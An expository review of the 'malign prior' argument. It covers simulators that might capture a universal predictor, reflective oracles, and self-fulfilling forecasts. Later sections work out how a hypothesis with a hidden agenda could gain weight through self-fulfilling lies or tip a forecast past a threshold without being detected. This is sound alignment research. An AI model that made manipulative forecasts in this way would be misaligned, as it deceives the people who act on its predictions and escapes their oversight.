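Xu replies that the argument needs only one suitable universe, because the simplest suitable one would have most of the influence over a given decision, however many others fail. Xu also argues that simulators with conflicting aims could coordinate. If a hundred groups of equal weight want different things, each can act with a probability of 1%, and all of them may find a hundredth of the expected gain worth the effort. This helps with coordination, but it doesn't show that the one suitable universe is simple enough.

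Wyeth's point that uneventful moments count against the simulators can be quantified. Suppose the malign hypothesis gives every important moment a 10% chance of an intervention. Each important moment without one multiplies the hypothesis's weight by 0.9, so about 66 such moments cancel a 10-bit lead. If the chance is 1%, it takes about 690. Simulators must intervene less often to keep their weight for longer, unless they can restart their simulations as Dai proposed.

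Threats may stay credible longer than promises. A commenter on Wyeth's post observed that people notice when a promised reward fails to arrive, but if a threatened punishment is due only when they disobey, those who obey get no evidence that the threat was empty. Another commenter warned that people may discover even a broken promise too late, if the simulators have asked for something irreversible such as a transfer of power.

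### If the evidence favours a simulation

Wyeth's earlier objection was that people should share the predictor's belief in the simulators if its reasoning is sound. This is right about some evidence. Kosoy gives the example of a physical constant whose exact value people could explain only by studying which universes simulators like to create, and suggests that an AI would then be entirely rational to reason about the world by reasoning about the simulators. That evidence would be available to everyone.

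The malign argument relies on evidence that only the predictor has, like the unusual point of view of the being in Kosoy's fable. So the predictor and its users could both reason well from their own positions and still disagree. Wyeth compares the predictor's inference to an old argument for God: it is surprising to be a thinking being instead of a rock, so perhaps a thinking being made the world and takes a personal interest in you.

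Kosoy proposes infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of induction whose hypotheses describe the world without bridge rules to an observer. Kosoy says this removes the astronomical advantage of malign hypotheses, though it doesn't eliminate them. A system could then ask for help whenever its serious hypotheses disagreed. Christiano replied that this safeguard fails if malign hypotheses hold more than 99.9999999% of the weight, so the honest description can be at most about 30 bits longer than the malign one, and doubted that removing bridge rules would be enough. Kosoy suspects that two observers in the same universe would reach the same beliefs under the new theory, but has no proof.

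The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who treats every belief in a simulation as a mistake, but it doesn't justify acting on a forecast supported only by the predictor's position.

### Whether a better decision theory would help

A commenter under Wyeth's post argued that malign priors are mainly a problem of decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Simulators copy an agent's data only if they expect to influence the agent. An agent that reliably refused to be influenced would give them no reason to copy its data, and so would have less reason to think it was in their simulation.

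Another commenter objected that an agent needs beliefs before it can decide anything, and that nothing marks a hypothesis as malign. The agent's model of the world just starts to predict terrible results from most of the available actions. The agent can't decide to ignore its beliefs on the grounds that they come from a malign hypothesis, because that is also a belief. The two didn't agree on how to define the refusal formally.

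Causal decision theory, under which an agent considers only what its choice causes, doesn't easily avoid the problem either. If an agent concludes that 99.9% of its copies are in simulations whose creators reward obedience, it will expect obeying to cause the best result.

nostalgebraist raised a different possibility. If everyone is inside some program and uses the universal prior to work out which one, would-be manipulators are also potential victims. Agents who knew that they all reasoned alike could see that everyone would be better off without manipulation, and each could refrain. One commenter largely agreed, but expected manipulation to stop because sensible agents wouldn't trust the unfiltered prior. On nostalgebraist's account they might be able to trust it, because nobody would have corrupted it. Neither outcome is safe for a naive predictor if even a few simulators reason differently.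 Christiano has also acknowledged that if no simulated agents think their choices can influence someone who merely reasons about them, the whole malign argument fails.

Christiano himself suggests choosing actions by their expected value and using induction only as a means to that end. Malign hypotheses might then dominate an agent's expectations about its experiences without dominating its decisions, since most of what it values may lie outside the simulations. This resembles Matolcsi's remedy for the oracle that advised surrender. Christiano's approach doesn't work if the agent learns its values by applying the same kind of induction to a human's experiences, because simulators could target that step instead.

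Better decision theory is therefore more promising for agents than for pure predictors. A system that only reports probabilities has no action to refuse and no stakes to weigh. Its users could weigh the stakes themselves, but they can't tell from a single probability how much of it comes from worlds where their decision matters.

### Objections that assume forecasts have no effect

Wentworth pointed out that the error-bound objection can fail when forecasts influence events, because the true source may then be missing from the predictor's hypotheses. On this view, whether the prior is malign depends on both where people use it and which programs it contains. Wentworth expected the problem to disappear once theorists could handle predictors that are part of the world they predict. Christiano saw no reason to expect this and thought an identical problem would remain if the predictor had a reflective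 oracle.

Something similar happens when the system acts. AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, uses a universal prior to choose actions that bring reward. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that AIXI doesn't explore enough to correct a bad prior, so the bias can last indefinitely. For any policy a program can follow, some universal prior makes AIXI stick to it, as long as the expected reward doesn't fall too low. Adding an exploration component reduces the problem.

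Feedback from forecasts to events mainly weakens the objections that rely on the simulators making a detectable mistake. Wyeth's argument from uneventful moments is one of these, because, like the error bound, it assumes that an intervention would eventually show up as a departure from what the honest hypothesis predicts. The bit counts of Cohen and Steiner and Wyeth's demands on Adversaria don't need that assumption, because they concern how much weight the simulators have before they alter anything. nostalgebraist's objection becomes harder to answer when forecasts affect events, because the simulators must also predict how people will respond to an output the simulators can't compute. The arguments about justified belief and decision theory already allow for people acting on forecasts.

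## Can an idealized predictor include itself among its hypotheses?

The plain universal predictor can't include itself among its hypotheses, because they are all computable and its own forecasts aren't. When people react to the forecasts, the true source of the data may therefore be missing from its hypotheses. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the more general difficulty. Traditional models place a reasoner outside its environment, but a real reasoner's models must fit inside the world they describe, and it must treat itself as another physical part of that world.

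Since 2015, theorists have built idealized predictors that include themselves among their hypotheses. The method prevents contradictions by allowing some answers to be random, but when several forecasts are consistent, it doesn't determine which one the predictor will give.

### A source that always contradicts the forecast

In the contrary sequence from Leike and Hutter's proof, each symbol is the one that the universal predictor considers less likely. The sequence still exists, but no program can print it, so the error bound doesn't apply. The predictor loses at least 1,000 bits on the first 1,000 symbols, while a forecaster who knew the rule and saw each forecast would lose nothing.

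A predictor can be accurate even when its hypotheses don't include the true source. Suppose its probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, and each symbol is then 1 with exactly the probability the predictor announced. Every forecast is correct, although this source isn't computable either. But the predictor no longer has a guarantee of accuracy, because its accuracy depends on how the world reacts to its forecasts.

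A simple pattern can be hard to learn when the rest of the data depend on the forecasts. Kusum describes a sequence that Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane constructed in 2011, in which every second symbol repeats the one before it and the other symbols depend on the predictor's forecasts. Although the repetition rule never fails, the predictor's probability for the correct symbol is below a fixed number less than 1 at infinitely many of the repeated positions. Rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 fixes this particular failure.

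Giving the hypotheses more computing power doesn't solve the general problem. Suppose they had access to a halting oracle, a device that reveals whether any ordinary program eventually stops. Programs with that oracle still couldn't compute the best predictor for this larger class. Kusum notes that with any deterministic oracle, the predictor remains too hard for its own hypotheses to compute.

### How a reflective oracle answers

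*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this problem with an oracle that sometimes answers at random. The oracle is a mathematical device that programs can consult, not an AI system. The programs can also toss coins, so each one has some probability of outputting 1.

A query consists of a program and a threshold between 0 and 1. It asks whether the program outputs 1 with a probability greater than the threshold, and the oracle follows three rules:

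- If the probability is greater than the threshold, the answer is 1.
- If it is less, the answer is 0.
- If the two are exactly equal, the oracle may answer 1 with any fixed probability, making a new random choice at each call.

The program in the query may consult the oracle, even about itself, since a program can contain a copy of its own code. A program can also estimate an unknown probability through a series of queries, first testing the threshold 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten queries narrow it to a width of about 1/1000.

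A fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such oracle exists. A table that gives the probability of answering 1 for every possible query determines how all the programs behave, even if its entries are wrong. That behaviour then determines whether the rules permit only 1, only 0, or any value from 0 to 1 for each entry. A reflective oracle is a fixed point of this process, a table whose entries are all permitted given the behaviour it produces. The proof requires random answers because, without them, the correct answer would jump from 0 to 1 as a probability crossed the threshold. A discontinuous reaction function may have no self-consistent forecast for the same reason.

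Fallenstein and colleagues also give a more elementary proof, for a finite collection of queries, that turns the queries into a game. Each query has a player who does best by choosing 1 if the program's probability is above the threshold and 0 if it is below. Extra players supply independent copies of the random answers. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The players' strategies in such an equilibrium give the oracle's answer probabilities. The game needs only three players for a single program that consults the oracle once about itself.

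### Two programs that ask about themselves

A program can query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2. The copying program outputs the answer, and the contrary program outputs the opposite. Fallenstein and colleagues use the contrary program as their example of a liar paradox, and the same rules settle both cases.

| Assumed probability of outputting 1 | Oracle's answer | Copying program | Contrary program |
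|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | 0 | Always outputs 0, so 0 is consistent | Always outputs 1, a contradiction |
| Exactly 1/2 | Random | Consistent if the answer is 1 half the time | Consistent if the answer is 1 half the time |
| Above 1/2 | 1 | Always outputs 1, so 1 is consistent | Always outputs 0, a contradiction |

The contrary program is consistent only with a probability of 1/2, while the copying program is consistent with 0, 1/2 and 1. On a graph of outcome against forecast, the two are equal along the diagonal. The contrary program's line jumps over the diagonal, but the random answers fill the gap with a vertical segment that crosses the diagonal at 1/2. For the copying program, the same segment adds a crossing at 1/2 to those at 0 and 1.

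Each of the copying program's three values belongs to a different reflective oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that one can fix an oracle's answers to some queries and still find consistent answers to all the others. So one can set the copying program's probability to 0, 1/2 or 1 and then complete the oracle, and the oracle's rules provide no basis for choosing among the three.

Heitzig's startup example works the same way. A program can use the oracle to find p, its own probability of outputting 1, and then output 1 with probability g(p), where g is the founder's reaction function. The only consistent values are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and a reflective oracle exists for each. This includes 0.8, even though repeated announcements would drift away from it, because the definition requires consistency but not stability. Self-reference no longer leads to contradictions, but choosing an oracle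 now implicitly chooses among the fixed points.

*Cooperative Oracles Introduction* treats this choice as a design decision. In its example, two players in a prisoner's dilemma each cooperate with exactly the probability that the other does. Every probability from 0 to 1 is consistent, and the post proposes choosing the oracle under which both cooperate. The general rule is to choose an outcome in which no player could do better without another doing worse. But for any player, some program has the opposite preferences, so every outcome would pass that test if all programs counted. The proposal therefore considers only players whose programs depend on one another.

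That rule requires preferences. A system that only reports probabilities has none of its own, so its designers would have to decide whose preferences to use, such as the founder's or the investors'.

### Predictors that belong to their own class

Fallenstein and colleagues applied reflective oracles to games. If each player consults the same oracle to find the better of two actions, the players always reach a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium results from some reflective oracle. For example, if two drivers must both keep left or both keep right, they will both keep left with one oracle and both keep right with another, and the theorem gives no basis for choosing between the two outcomes.

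A predictor needs more than this, because it must weigh infinitely many hypotheses and still be one of them. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor took a first step in 2015 by extending the method to sequences of decisions. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) states that its proof that the mixture belongs to its own class works only if a program can calculate each hypothesis's weight to any chosen precision. The usual simplicity weights don't meet this condition. A program can raise its estimate of a weight by finding shorter descriptions of the hypothesis, but it may never be able to confirm that it has found the shortest.

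Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein applied the method to a game theory problem that resembles the predictor's. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players in a repeated game learn to predict one another if each gives some probability, a "grain of truth", to what the others actually do. It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) constructs such a class with a reflective oracle. The paper's agents use Thompson sampling, picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting as if it were true. They converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, but the theorem doesn't specify which one.

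The 2016 paper also proved that a limit-computable reflective oracle exists. This means that a program can produce a series of guesses that converge on the oracle's answers, although nobody can tell when a guess has become accurate. Reflective oracles are therefore much closer to being computable than the original existence proof suggested. The program converges on one particular oracle, but the proof requires only that this oracle be reflective.

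Wyeth and colleagues extended this result to alphabets of more than two symbols and corrected the earlier treatment of Kalai and Lehrer's problem. They also showed how to build the mixture with ordinary simplicity weights. A mixture forecasts the next symbol by dividing the probability of the longer string by the probability of the string so far. A program can approximate both probabilities from below, but the ratio of those approximations may be too high or too low. Wyeth and colleagues use a program that contains its own code, so it can use the oracle to measure the probability it gave to the string so far and divide by that. The resulting predictor belongs to its own class of hypotheses and satisfies the inequality behind the universal predictor's error bound.

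This brings the contrary source back within the bound. A short program can use the oracle to find which symbol the predictor gives the higher probability, then print the other one. Each time it does so, the predictor loses over 1 bit more than a forecaster who knew the program would. If the program's shortest description is 50 bits long, this can happen at most 50 times on average. At all remaining steps, the forecast must be exactly 1/2, where the oracle may answer at random.

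Kusum also shows that any hypothesis a program can calculate from the predictor's forecasts belongs to the class, and that its total log-loss advantage over the predictor is at most the length of that program plus a constant. The predictor therefore learns when every second symbol repeats the one before, even if the source uses the predictor's forecasts to choose the other symbols. It is also calibrated on every sequence, in a suitably weighted sense. The theorems hold for any reflective oracle fixed at the start, so these measures of accuracy cannot be used to choose among them.

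Some programs run forever without printing a symbol, and the oracle must also choose probabilities for what they would print. If such a program never consults the oracle, any choice is allowed. These arbitrary choices don't weaken the error bound when the real source keeps producing symbols, but they do affect early forecasts.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, developed an alternative that leaves this missing probability unassigned. Their oracle answers questions only about the mixture's own forecasts, not about every program. They proved that such an oracle exists for every universal prior that a program can approach from below. But each hypothesis may consult the oracle only a limited number of times per symbol, so agents cannot plan over an infinite future. The agents predict their own actions as well as their observations. In a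 prisoner's dilemma against an identical copy, such an agent can treat its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate.

The existence theorem doesn't make the forecasts unique, even for fixed weights and data. Suppose a copying hypothesis has 20% of the current weight and prints whichever symbol the oracle reports as more likely. The other hypotheses together give 1 a probability of 1/2, whatever the oracle answers. If the oracle answers 1, the mixture gives 1 a probability of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6, which is above 1/2, so the answer is correct. If it answers 0, that probability is 0.4, so the answer is also correct. The oracle can also answer 0 or 1 at random with equal chance, which makes the probability exactly 0.5.

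An agent that predicts its own later actions instead of planning them may also never test a false belief about itself. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) describes such an agent, which swims well and wants to cross to another island but may worry that it will choose to sink after jumping in. If it never jumps, it never gets the evidence that would correct this belief. Wyeth tried to prove that an agent with enough initial trust in itself would act almost optimally, but later found a gap in the proof. A specially chosen cooperative oracle might repair the proof, though Wyeth doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

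### Simulators who share the oracle

These theorems concern prediction and games rather than malign hypotheses, but together they support an inference about the simulators. One objection to the malign-prior argument was that simulators live inside a program, and no program can calculate the forecasts they want to influence. With a reflective oracle, the predictor is a program that consults the oracle, so any other program with the same oracle can use it to query the predictor. Simulators whose universe included the oracle could therefore measure the predictor's forecast after any history to any precision. If a program with the oracle also describes how people respond to forecasts, the simulators could query that program and compare the results of different lies. They would no longer depend on a chain of increasingly coarse approximations, which was nostalgebraist's main concern.

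Shared access to a reflective oracle could also ease the coordination problem that *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* raises for rival groups of simulators, because the groups could ask the oracle about one another's programs directly. Both points favour Christiano over Wentworth on whether a theory of embedded predictors would remove the malign-prior problem.

The inference weakens the computability objection only for simulators who can use the oracle. Conway's Game of Life has no rule that consults one, so the oracle would not help its inhabitants. Adding such a rule might take few bits, but intelligent life would still have to evolve in that universe, discover the rule and learn to write queries with it. Nobody has estimated how many bits those conditions would add. Cohen's and Steiner's comparisons of description lengths also remain unsettled. Since nobody can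 run a reflective oracle, nostalgebraist's doubts about practical approximations still apply.

The oracle also helps the honest hypothesis, because it lets the predictor's hypotheses include a world that reacts to the forecasts. The error bound then applies again, though it still permits a rare, well-timed mistake. Kusum's result bounds the total log-loss advantage that simulators can gain over the predictor if they calculate their predictions only from its forecasts.

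Simulators can consult the oracle but can't replace it, since it is fixed before any data arrive. They may still affect which forecasts are consistent, because the oracle's answers must match the behaviour of every program, including theirs. In the example with forecasts of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, suppose simulators hold 30% of the weight and predict 1 with certainty. The copying hypothesis still has 20%, and the remaining 50% still gives 1 a probability of 1/2. The forecast is then at least 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 whatever the oracle answers, so the oracle must answer 1, and the only consistent forecast is 0.55 + 0.2 = 0.75.

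## What happens to a manipulative hypothesis when its forecasts can make themselves true?

If forecasts don't affect events, simulators who alter a forecast usually cause their hypothesis to lose weight, because the forecast turns out wrong. If people respond to the forecast in a way that makes it come true, the hypothesis may gain weight. Vanessa Kosoy pointed this out in a comment on *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John Maxwell, 2019). The Predict-O-Matic is a fictional machine that answers questions about the future, from a story by the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski. Kosoy first gives a simple model of self-fulfilling forecasts, then considers what happens if some of the predictor's hypotheses are agents.

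### Learning from outcomes that the predictor caused

In each round of Kosoy's model, a predictor announces one of two outcomes, A or B. If it announces A, A happens 99% of the time. If it announces B, B always happens. The predictor doesn't account for this influence. It assumes A occurs with some fixed frequency, independently in each round, and uses Bayes' rule to estimate that frequency.

The predictor announces an outcome drawn at random according to its current probabilities. Kosoy considered this the most practical format for questions such as what the next US president will say in an inauguration speech. Every particular speech is improbable, so the most probable one could be very atypical. A list of all possible speeches with their probabilities would be impossibly long.

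Kosoy claims that this predictor will end up announcing B almost every time, provided its prior gives some probability to every range of frequencies. Suppose A has happened in half the rounds so far, so the predictor announces it half the time. A will happen in only 49.5% of new rounds (0.99 × 50%). The predictor lowers its estimate and announces A less often, which makes A rarer still. The reaction function is g(p) = 0.99p, and its only fixed point is 0.

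Kosoy doesn't give the speed of this process, but it follows from the model. With a smooth prior, the predictor's probability for A soon comes close to A's share of past rounds. If A has happened a times in n rounds, the next round adds 0.99 × a/n to the count on average. A count that grows at this rate is proportional to n^0.99, so A's share of all rounds is proportional to

n^0.99 / n = n^(−0.01).

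A theorem about urns confirms this. With a uniform prior, the model is equivalent to an urn that starts with one A ball and one B ball. In each round, someone draws a ball at random to decide the announcement, puts it back, and adds a ball for the outcome that follows. *Almost sure and moment convergence for triangular Pólya urns* (Janson, 2024) covers urns of this kind, where drawing a B ball never adds an A ball. In Kosoy's case, the number of A balls divided by n^0.99 converges to a positive number that differs from run to run. Early luck therefore affects A's share of the balls at any given time, but not the rate at which that share declines.

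That rate is extremely slow. The average probability of A starts at 0.5 and is still about 0.44 after a million rounds and 0.41 after a billion. Halving it takes about 10^30 times as many rounds. Kosoy's claim is true in the limit, but with these numbers nobody would ever see B take over. The decline is faster if B has a larger advantage. For example, if an announcement of A came true only 90% of the time, the average probability of A would be about 0.14 after a million rounds.

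If both announcements always came true, neither would have an advantage. The model would then be Pólya's urn, in which each draw adds another ball of the colour drawn. As Pemantle's *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* explains, the share of each colour converges, but to a random limit. The predictor would keep announcing A and B in whatever proportion the early rounds happened to produce.

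Training for accuracy also doesn't determine which self-fulfilling forecast a predictor makes. The post *predictors as agents* originally argued that it would lead the predictor towards whichever one was easiest to get right, but an update withdrew the argument. If a predictor gives 70% to one self-fulfilling forecast and 30% to another, the outcomes will also split 70 to 30, so training doesn't push it towards either. A commenter described a procedure that repeatedly simulates about a million outcomes from its current answer and moves 1% of the way towards the answer those outcomes support. In the commenter's example, which has two stable fixed points, the procedure settles on the one with the higher expected log loss.

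### When early luck decides

Kosoy's result depends on a prior that covers every frequency. With fewer hypotheses, A can take over permanently. In *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, Dai, Chen and Qian (2026) studied a decision-maker who has two models, both of which may be wrong. The decision-maker picks one at random, according to the models' current probabilities, and acts as if it were true. If the models recommend different actions, the long-run result depends on the evidence each action produces.

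| Evidence from acting on a model | Long-run result |
|---|---|
| Supports whichever model the decision-maker used | One model takes over, and early luck helps decide which |
| Supports the same model in both cases | That model takes over |
| Supports whichever model the decision-maker didn't use | Beliefs fluctuate forever |

Dai and colleagues illustrate this with a firm that must choose between a high and a low price. If the firm overestimates how sensitive its customers are to price, it eventually settles on one price, possibly the wrong one. If it underestimates their sensitivity, it may alternate between the two forever. When it alternates, the high price brings in fewer sales than either of its models predicted, which supports the model in which the low price is better. The low price then brings in more sales than either predicted, which supports the model in which the high price is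 better.

Suppose Kosoy's predictor had only two hypotheses, that A happens 99% of the time and that A happens 1% of the time. Announcing A would usually produce evidence for the 99% hypothesis, and announcing B would produce evidence for the 1% hypothesis. If the two start with equal weight, the 99% hypothesis comes to dominate in about 49% of runs. If it starts with 99 times the weight of the other, it dominates in about 98%. The predictor no longer settles on B every time, even though people respond to announcements exactly as before.

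Similar results hold for predictors that announce a probability. The founder's startup had three self-consistent forecasts: 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. An oracle could forecast a long series of such startups by announcing the share that have succeeded so far. *The two-nest ants process on triangle-series-parallel graphs* (2026) restates a theorem that covers this case. If the reaction function is smooth, the share converges to a fixed point where the function's slope is at most 1, which rules out 0.8. *On some generalized reinforced random walks on integers* (2008) adds that every stable fixed point has a positive probability of being the limit. The oracle's forecasts will therefore converge to either 0.1 or 0.9, and the first few startups could determine which.

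The slope also explains why Kosoy's predictor is so slow. When the slope is between 1/2 and 1, the distance to a stable fixed point shrinks roughly as n^(slope − 1). The slope at 0.9 is 0.79, so halving the distance takes about 30 times as many startups. In Kosoy's model the slope is 0.99, so the distance shrinks much more slowly.

### Reaching a fixed point without searching for one

Maxwell had argued in a post that predictors wouldn't make self-fulfilling forecasts by default. On this view, a machine-learning system treats data about itself like any other data. To choose a forecast because it would fulfil itself, the system would have to know its answer before working it out, which Maxwell compared to time travel. A well-known stock analyst might notice that a column calling Acme Corp overvalued would make investors sell, and that Acme would then no longer be overvalued. The analyst could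 then look for a column that would still be right after people had read it. Maxwell argued that this search is an extra step that an ordinary predictor doesn't perform.

Demski replied that a predictor could predict its own next output well without knowing it exactly, and could reach a fixed point without searching for one. Suppose someone often does what the predictor forecasts, whenever they can see how. Their behaviour becomes a little more regular, the predictor learns the pattern, and its next forecasts make the behaviour more regular still, until they reach a fixed point. A predictor that anticipates this process may go straight to the result. Demski also thought that some predictors might never settle and would keep giving inconsistent answers.

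In a follow-up post, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell accepted that there were several such routes. In one, operators keep asking the same question, and each time the predictor accounts for how people will respond to its previous answer, until the answer stops changing. Another involves two predictors, the first of which forecasts by revising a story until it seems plausible and assumes that the second is always right. If an important person in the story consults the second predictor, any version in which that predictor is wrong will seem implausible. The first may therefore keep revising until the second's forecast matches the outcome, even if the first has no model of itself. Maxwell wasn't sure that this would always work, since correcting one part of the story could make another less plausible.

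The mathematics mostly supports Demski. The oracle that announces the past success rate reaches a stable fixed point even though it only counts. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) proves a more general result, with no assumptions about how people respond, for any "no-regret" learner, meaning one whose average loss eventually comes close to that of the best single model in hindsight. If someone picks at random among all the models such a learner has used, no single model would do noticeably better on the data this mixture produces.

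This guarantee covers the mixture, not each forecast in it. Farina and Perdomo illustrate this with a contrary source, for which no forecast is self-consistent. A learner that uses only the latest outcome will alternate between 0 and 1 forever. One that averages all past outcomes will make forecasts ever closer to 1/2, although the event's probability is never 1/2. So Maxwell was right that a predictor need not output fixed points, but it can still drift towards one where one exists.

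Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, traced the disagreement to different assumptions about training. If engineers collect all the training data in advance, the predictor's forecasts can't affect the outcomes that determine its loss. If they let it make forecasts about the real world and then train it on what happens, models that find fixed points have an advantage. Maxwell had the first kind of training in mind and thought the second sounded more like reinforcement learning. Kosoy's model fits the second kind, because the predictor updates on outcomes that its announcements influenced.

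### How an altered forecast can add weight

Kosoy's second remark is about hypotheses that are intelligent agents planning a treacherous turn, like the simulators in Christiano's argument. A hypothesis that alters its forecast loses weight if the forecast proves false, though perhaps too late to matter, and becomes stronger if the forecast fulfils itself.

Suppose the simulators' hypothesis gives an event a probability of 0.99, an honest rival gives it 0.01, and the simulators start with a 10-bit lead. Whether or not the event happens, one hypothesis will have given the outcome 99 times the probability that the other did, so it gains log₂ 99, or about 6.6 bits, on the other.

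| Result of the altered forecast | Change in the simulators' lead | New lead | Simulators' share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event doesn't happen | −6.6 bits | 3.4 bits | 91% |
| The event happens | +6.6 bits | 16.6 bits | 99.999% |

After a second failure, the simulators would have only about 9% of the weight. If their forecasts can't affect the data, they can tell very few bold lies before losing most of their influence. If their forecasts make themselves true, the simulators can keep making them indefinitely, and the predictor's record will look excellent.

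The simulators' hypothesis may still lose weight if its forecast only partly fulfils itself. Suppose the announcement raises the event's probability from 1% to 30%. A hypothesis that gave the event 0.99 would then lose about 2.7 bits on average to one that still gave it 0.01. If a forecast of 0.3 had the same effect on the event, it would gain about 1.1 bits on average over that same rival. The simulators therefore do best with self-consistent forecasts, which match the probabilities they bring about.

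Self-fulfilling forecasts weaken one argument for expecting honest hypotheses to outweigh manipulative ones. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that a hypothesis with a hidden agenda would face two penalties. It would need extra bits to describe the agent, which would reduce its prior weight. It would also risk predicting real data less well whenever it pursued its agenda. The second penalty disappears for forecasts that come true because people hear them. The first remains, although Xu argued that agents who evolve inside a simple universe add almost nothing to a program's length.

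Simulators would also need to find a forecast that both fulfils itself and serves their goals. *Language processing in humans and computers* (2024) describes how a learning machine could build a self-confirming model of Bob, a person who relies on it to decide what to do. The machine learns how Bob's behaviour depends on its model of him, and can then construct a model that always leads him to behave as the model predicts. This shows that self-confirming models can exist, but not that one exists for every outcome simulators might want.

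### A rival that expects people to respond

The 6.6-bit gain depends on the honest rival being wrong about the event. A rival that models the effect of the announcement would also give the event a probability of 0.99. The relative weight of the two hypotheses would then stay the same, so the simulators would gain nothing.

Suppose that describing how people respond to forecasts adds 40 bits to the honest hypothesis. A simpler honest hypothesis that ignores the response starts 40 bits ahead but loses about 6.6 bits each time a forecast fulfils itself, so the longer one overtakes it after seven such forecasts. From then on, the simulators can't increase their lead over the best honest hypothesis this way. Their total gain is therefore at most 40 bits, the length of the missing description. This is still a large gain, because a few dozen bits could decide the contest.

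The predictor must also have such a rival among its hypotheses. A plain universal predictor might not have one, but a predictor with a reflective oracle can. Maxwell's objection about time travel doesn't apply when there is a reflective oracle, because the oracle's answers are already consistent with whatever the predictor forecasts.

Even without an oracle, a crude self-model may be enough to make a predictor's forecasts manipulative. A commenter called Bunthut, who won Maxwell's prize, imagined a predictor that believes "the metal box on your desk", which is the predictor itself, always makes whichever self-fulfilling forecast leads to the most paperclips. Someone asks how likely their digital records are to survive for 100 years. A low forecast would make them neglect the records and rely on paper, which requires paperclips. The predictor concludes that the box will announce the lowest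 self-fulfilling probability. Announcing that number will make it correct, so the predictor gives it as its answer, and its belief about the box comes true only because it held that belief.

Bunthut's example shows that honest rivals provide only limited protection. A rival that accounts for people's response can stop the simulators from gaining weight, but it will not contradict their forecast if it predicts that the forecast will come true. In the startup example, it would agree with an announcement of either 0.1 or 0.9, so the simulators could still choose between them.

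### How much weight the simulators need

The gain also requires people to hear the simulators' forecast, which depends on how the predictor combines its hypotheses. Kosoy's predictor announces a single random draw, so a hypothesis with 5% of the weight determines about one announcement in twenty. If the event happens only when the predictor announces it, an altered forecast will usually fail, and the hypothesis will lose about 6 bits on average. With the probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 used above, it breaks even only if it has half the weight. This agrees with Kosoy's condition that a self-fulfilling hypothesis must start out sufficiently probable. Self-fulfilment therefore helps simulators who already dominate the predictor stay in control, but is much less useful to those with little weight.

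A predictor that reports a probability averages its hypotheses' forecasts instead. If simulators with 5% of the weight give an event a probability of 1.0, they can raise the report by at most five percentage points. This is usually too little to matter, but in the startup example it could push the report above the unstable threshold at 0.8, so that repeated announcements lead to 0.9 rather than 0.1.

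| Report without the simulators | Report if 5% of the weight is on 1.0 | Weight on 1.0 needed to reach 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.145 | 78% |
| 0.40 | 0.43 | 67% |
| 0.70 | 0.715 | 33% |
| 0.79 | 0.8005 | 4.8% |

In the last row, a weight of 5% is just enough to change the final result. The first report has little effect, since the founder's chance of success is 80.1% after a report of 0.8005 and 78.8% after one of 0.79. But later reports build on that difference. Even if the simulators do nothing more, the reports reach 0.89 after about 45 rounds instead of falling towards 0.1.

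Giving the startup's success a probability of 1.0 is risky, because the hypothesis loses all its weight if the startup fails. Simulators whose hypothesis has 10% of the weight could be more careful. If they gave success a probability of 0.9 while the other hypotheses gave it 0.79, the reported probability would be 0.801. The startup would succeed about 80% of the time, so their hypothesis would lose only about 0.06 bits on average from this small exaggeration, and nobody could distinguish it from an ordinary error in the data.

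An ordinary error could also push the report across the threshold, in either direction. Simulators do better than chance only if they know where the threshold is and can tell that the honest report will fall just short of it. They would need a detailed model of how investors and employees respond and a good estimate of the forecasts of the predictor's other hypotheses. Small weights are dangerous only when the honest forecast is already close to the threshold.

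## Would a preference for simplicity pick a manipulative forecast?

A predictor that knows how investors will respond can work out that 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 are all self-consistent forecasts of the startup's success, but it still has to give one of them. Simplicity is an obvious tie-breaker for a universal predictor. The malign-prior argument suggests that using it would let simulators choose the forecast.

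Nobody seems to have published that argument in full. Kosoy's remark that a self-fulfilling forecast strengthens a manipulative hypothesis comes close, but it concerns how hypotheses gain weight, not what breaks a tie. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) discusses self-fulfilling prophecies and capture by simulators as separate dangers of relying on a predictive model, and doesn't address whether one makes the other worse. A commenter on *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* names hidden goals and forecasts that influence events as two faults that error bounds can't rule out, but doesn't connect them either. The cases for and against the combined argument are therefore inferences from work on narrower questions.

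### What accuracy leaves undecided

A preference for simplicity can decide between forecasts only when accuracy doesn't. A perfect forecaster's log loss is 0.72 bits at a forecast of 0.8 but 0.47 bits at 0.1 and 0.9, so accuracy counts against 0.8 and leaves the other two tied.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove a more general version. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster who can't influence events gets the best expected score only by reporting its true beliefs. Log loss and the squared-error score that weather forecasters use are both strictly proper. Under any such rule, a self-consistent forecast that lies between two others, as 0.8 does, never has the best expected score of the three.

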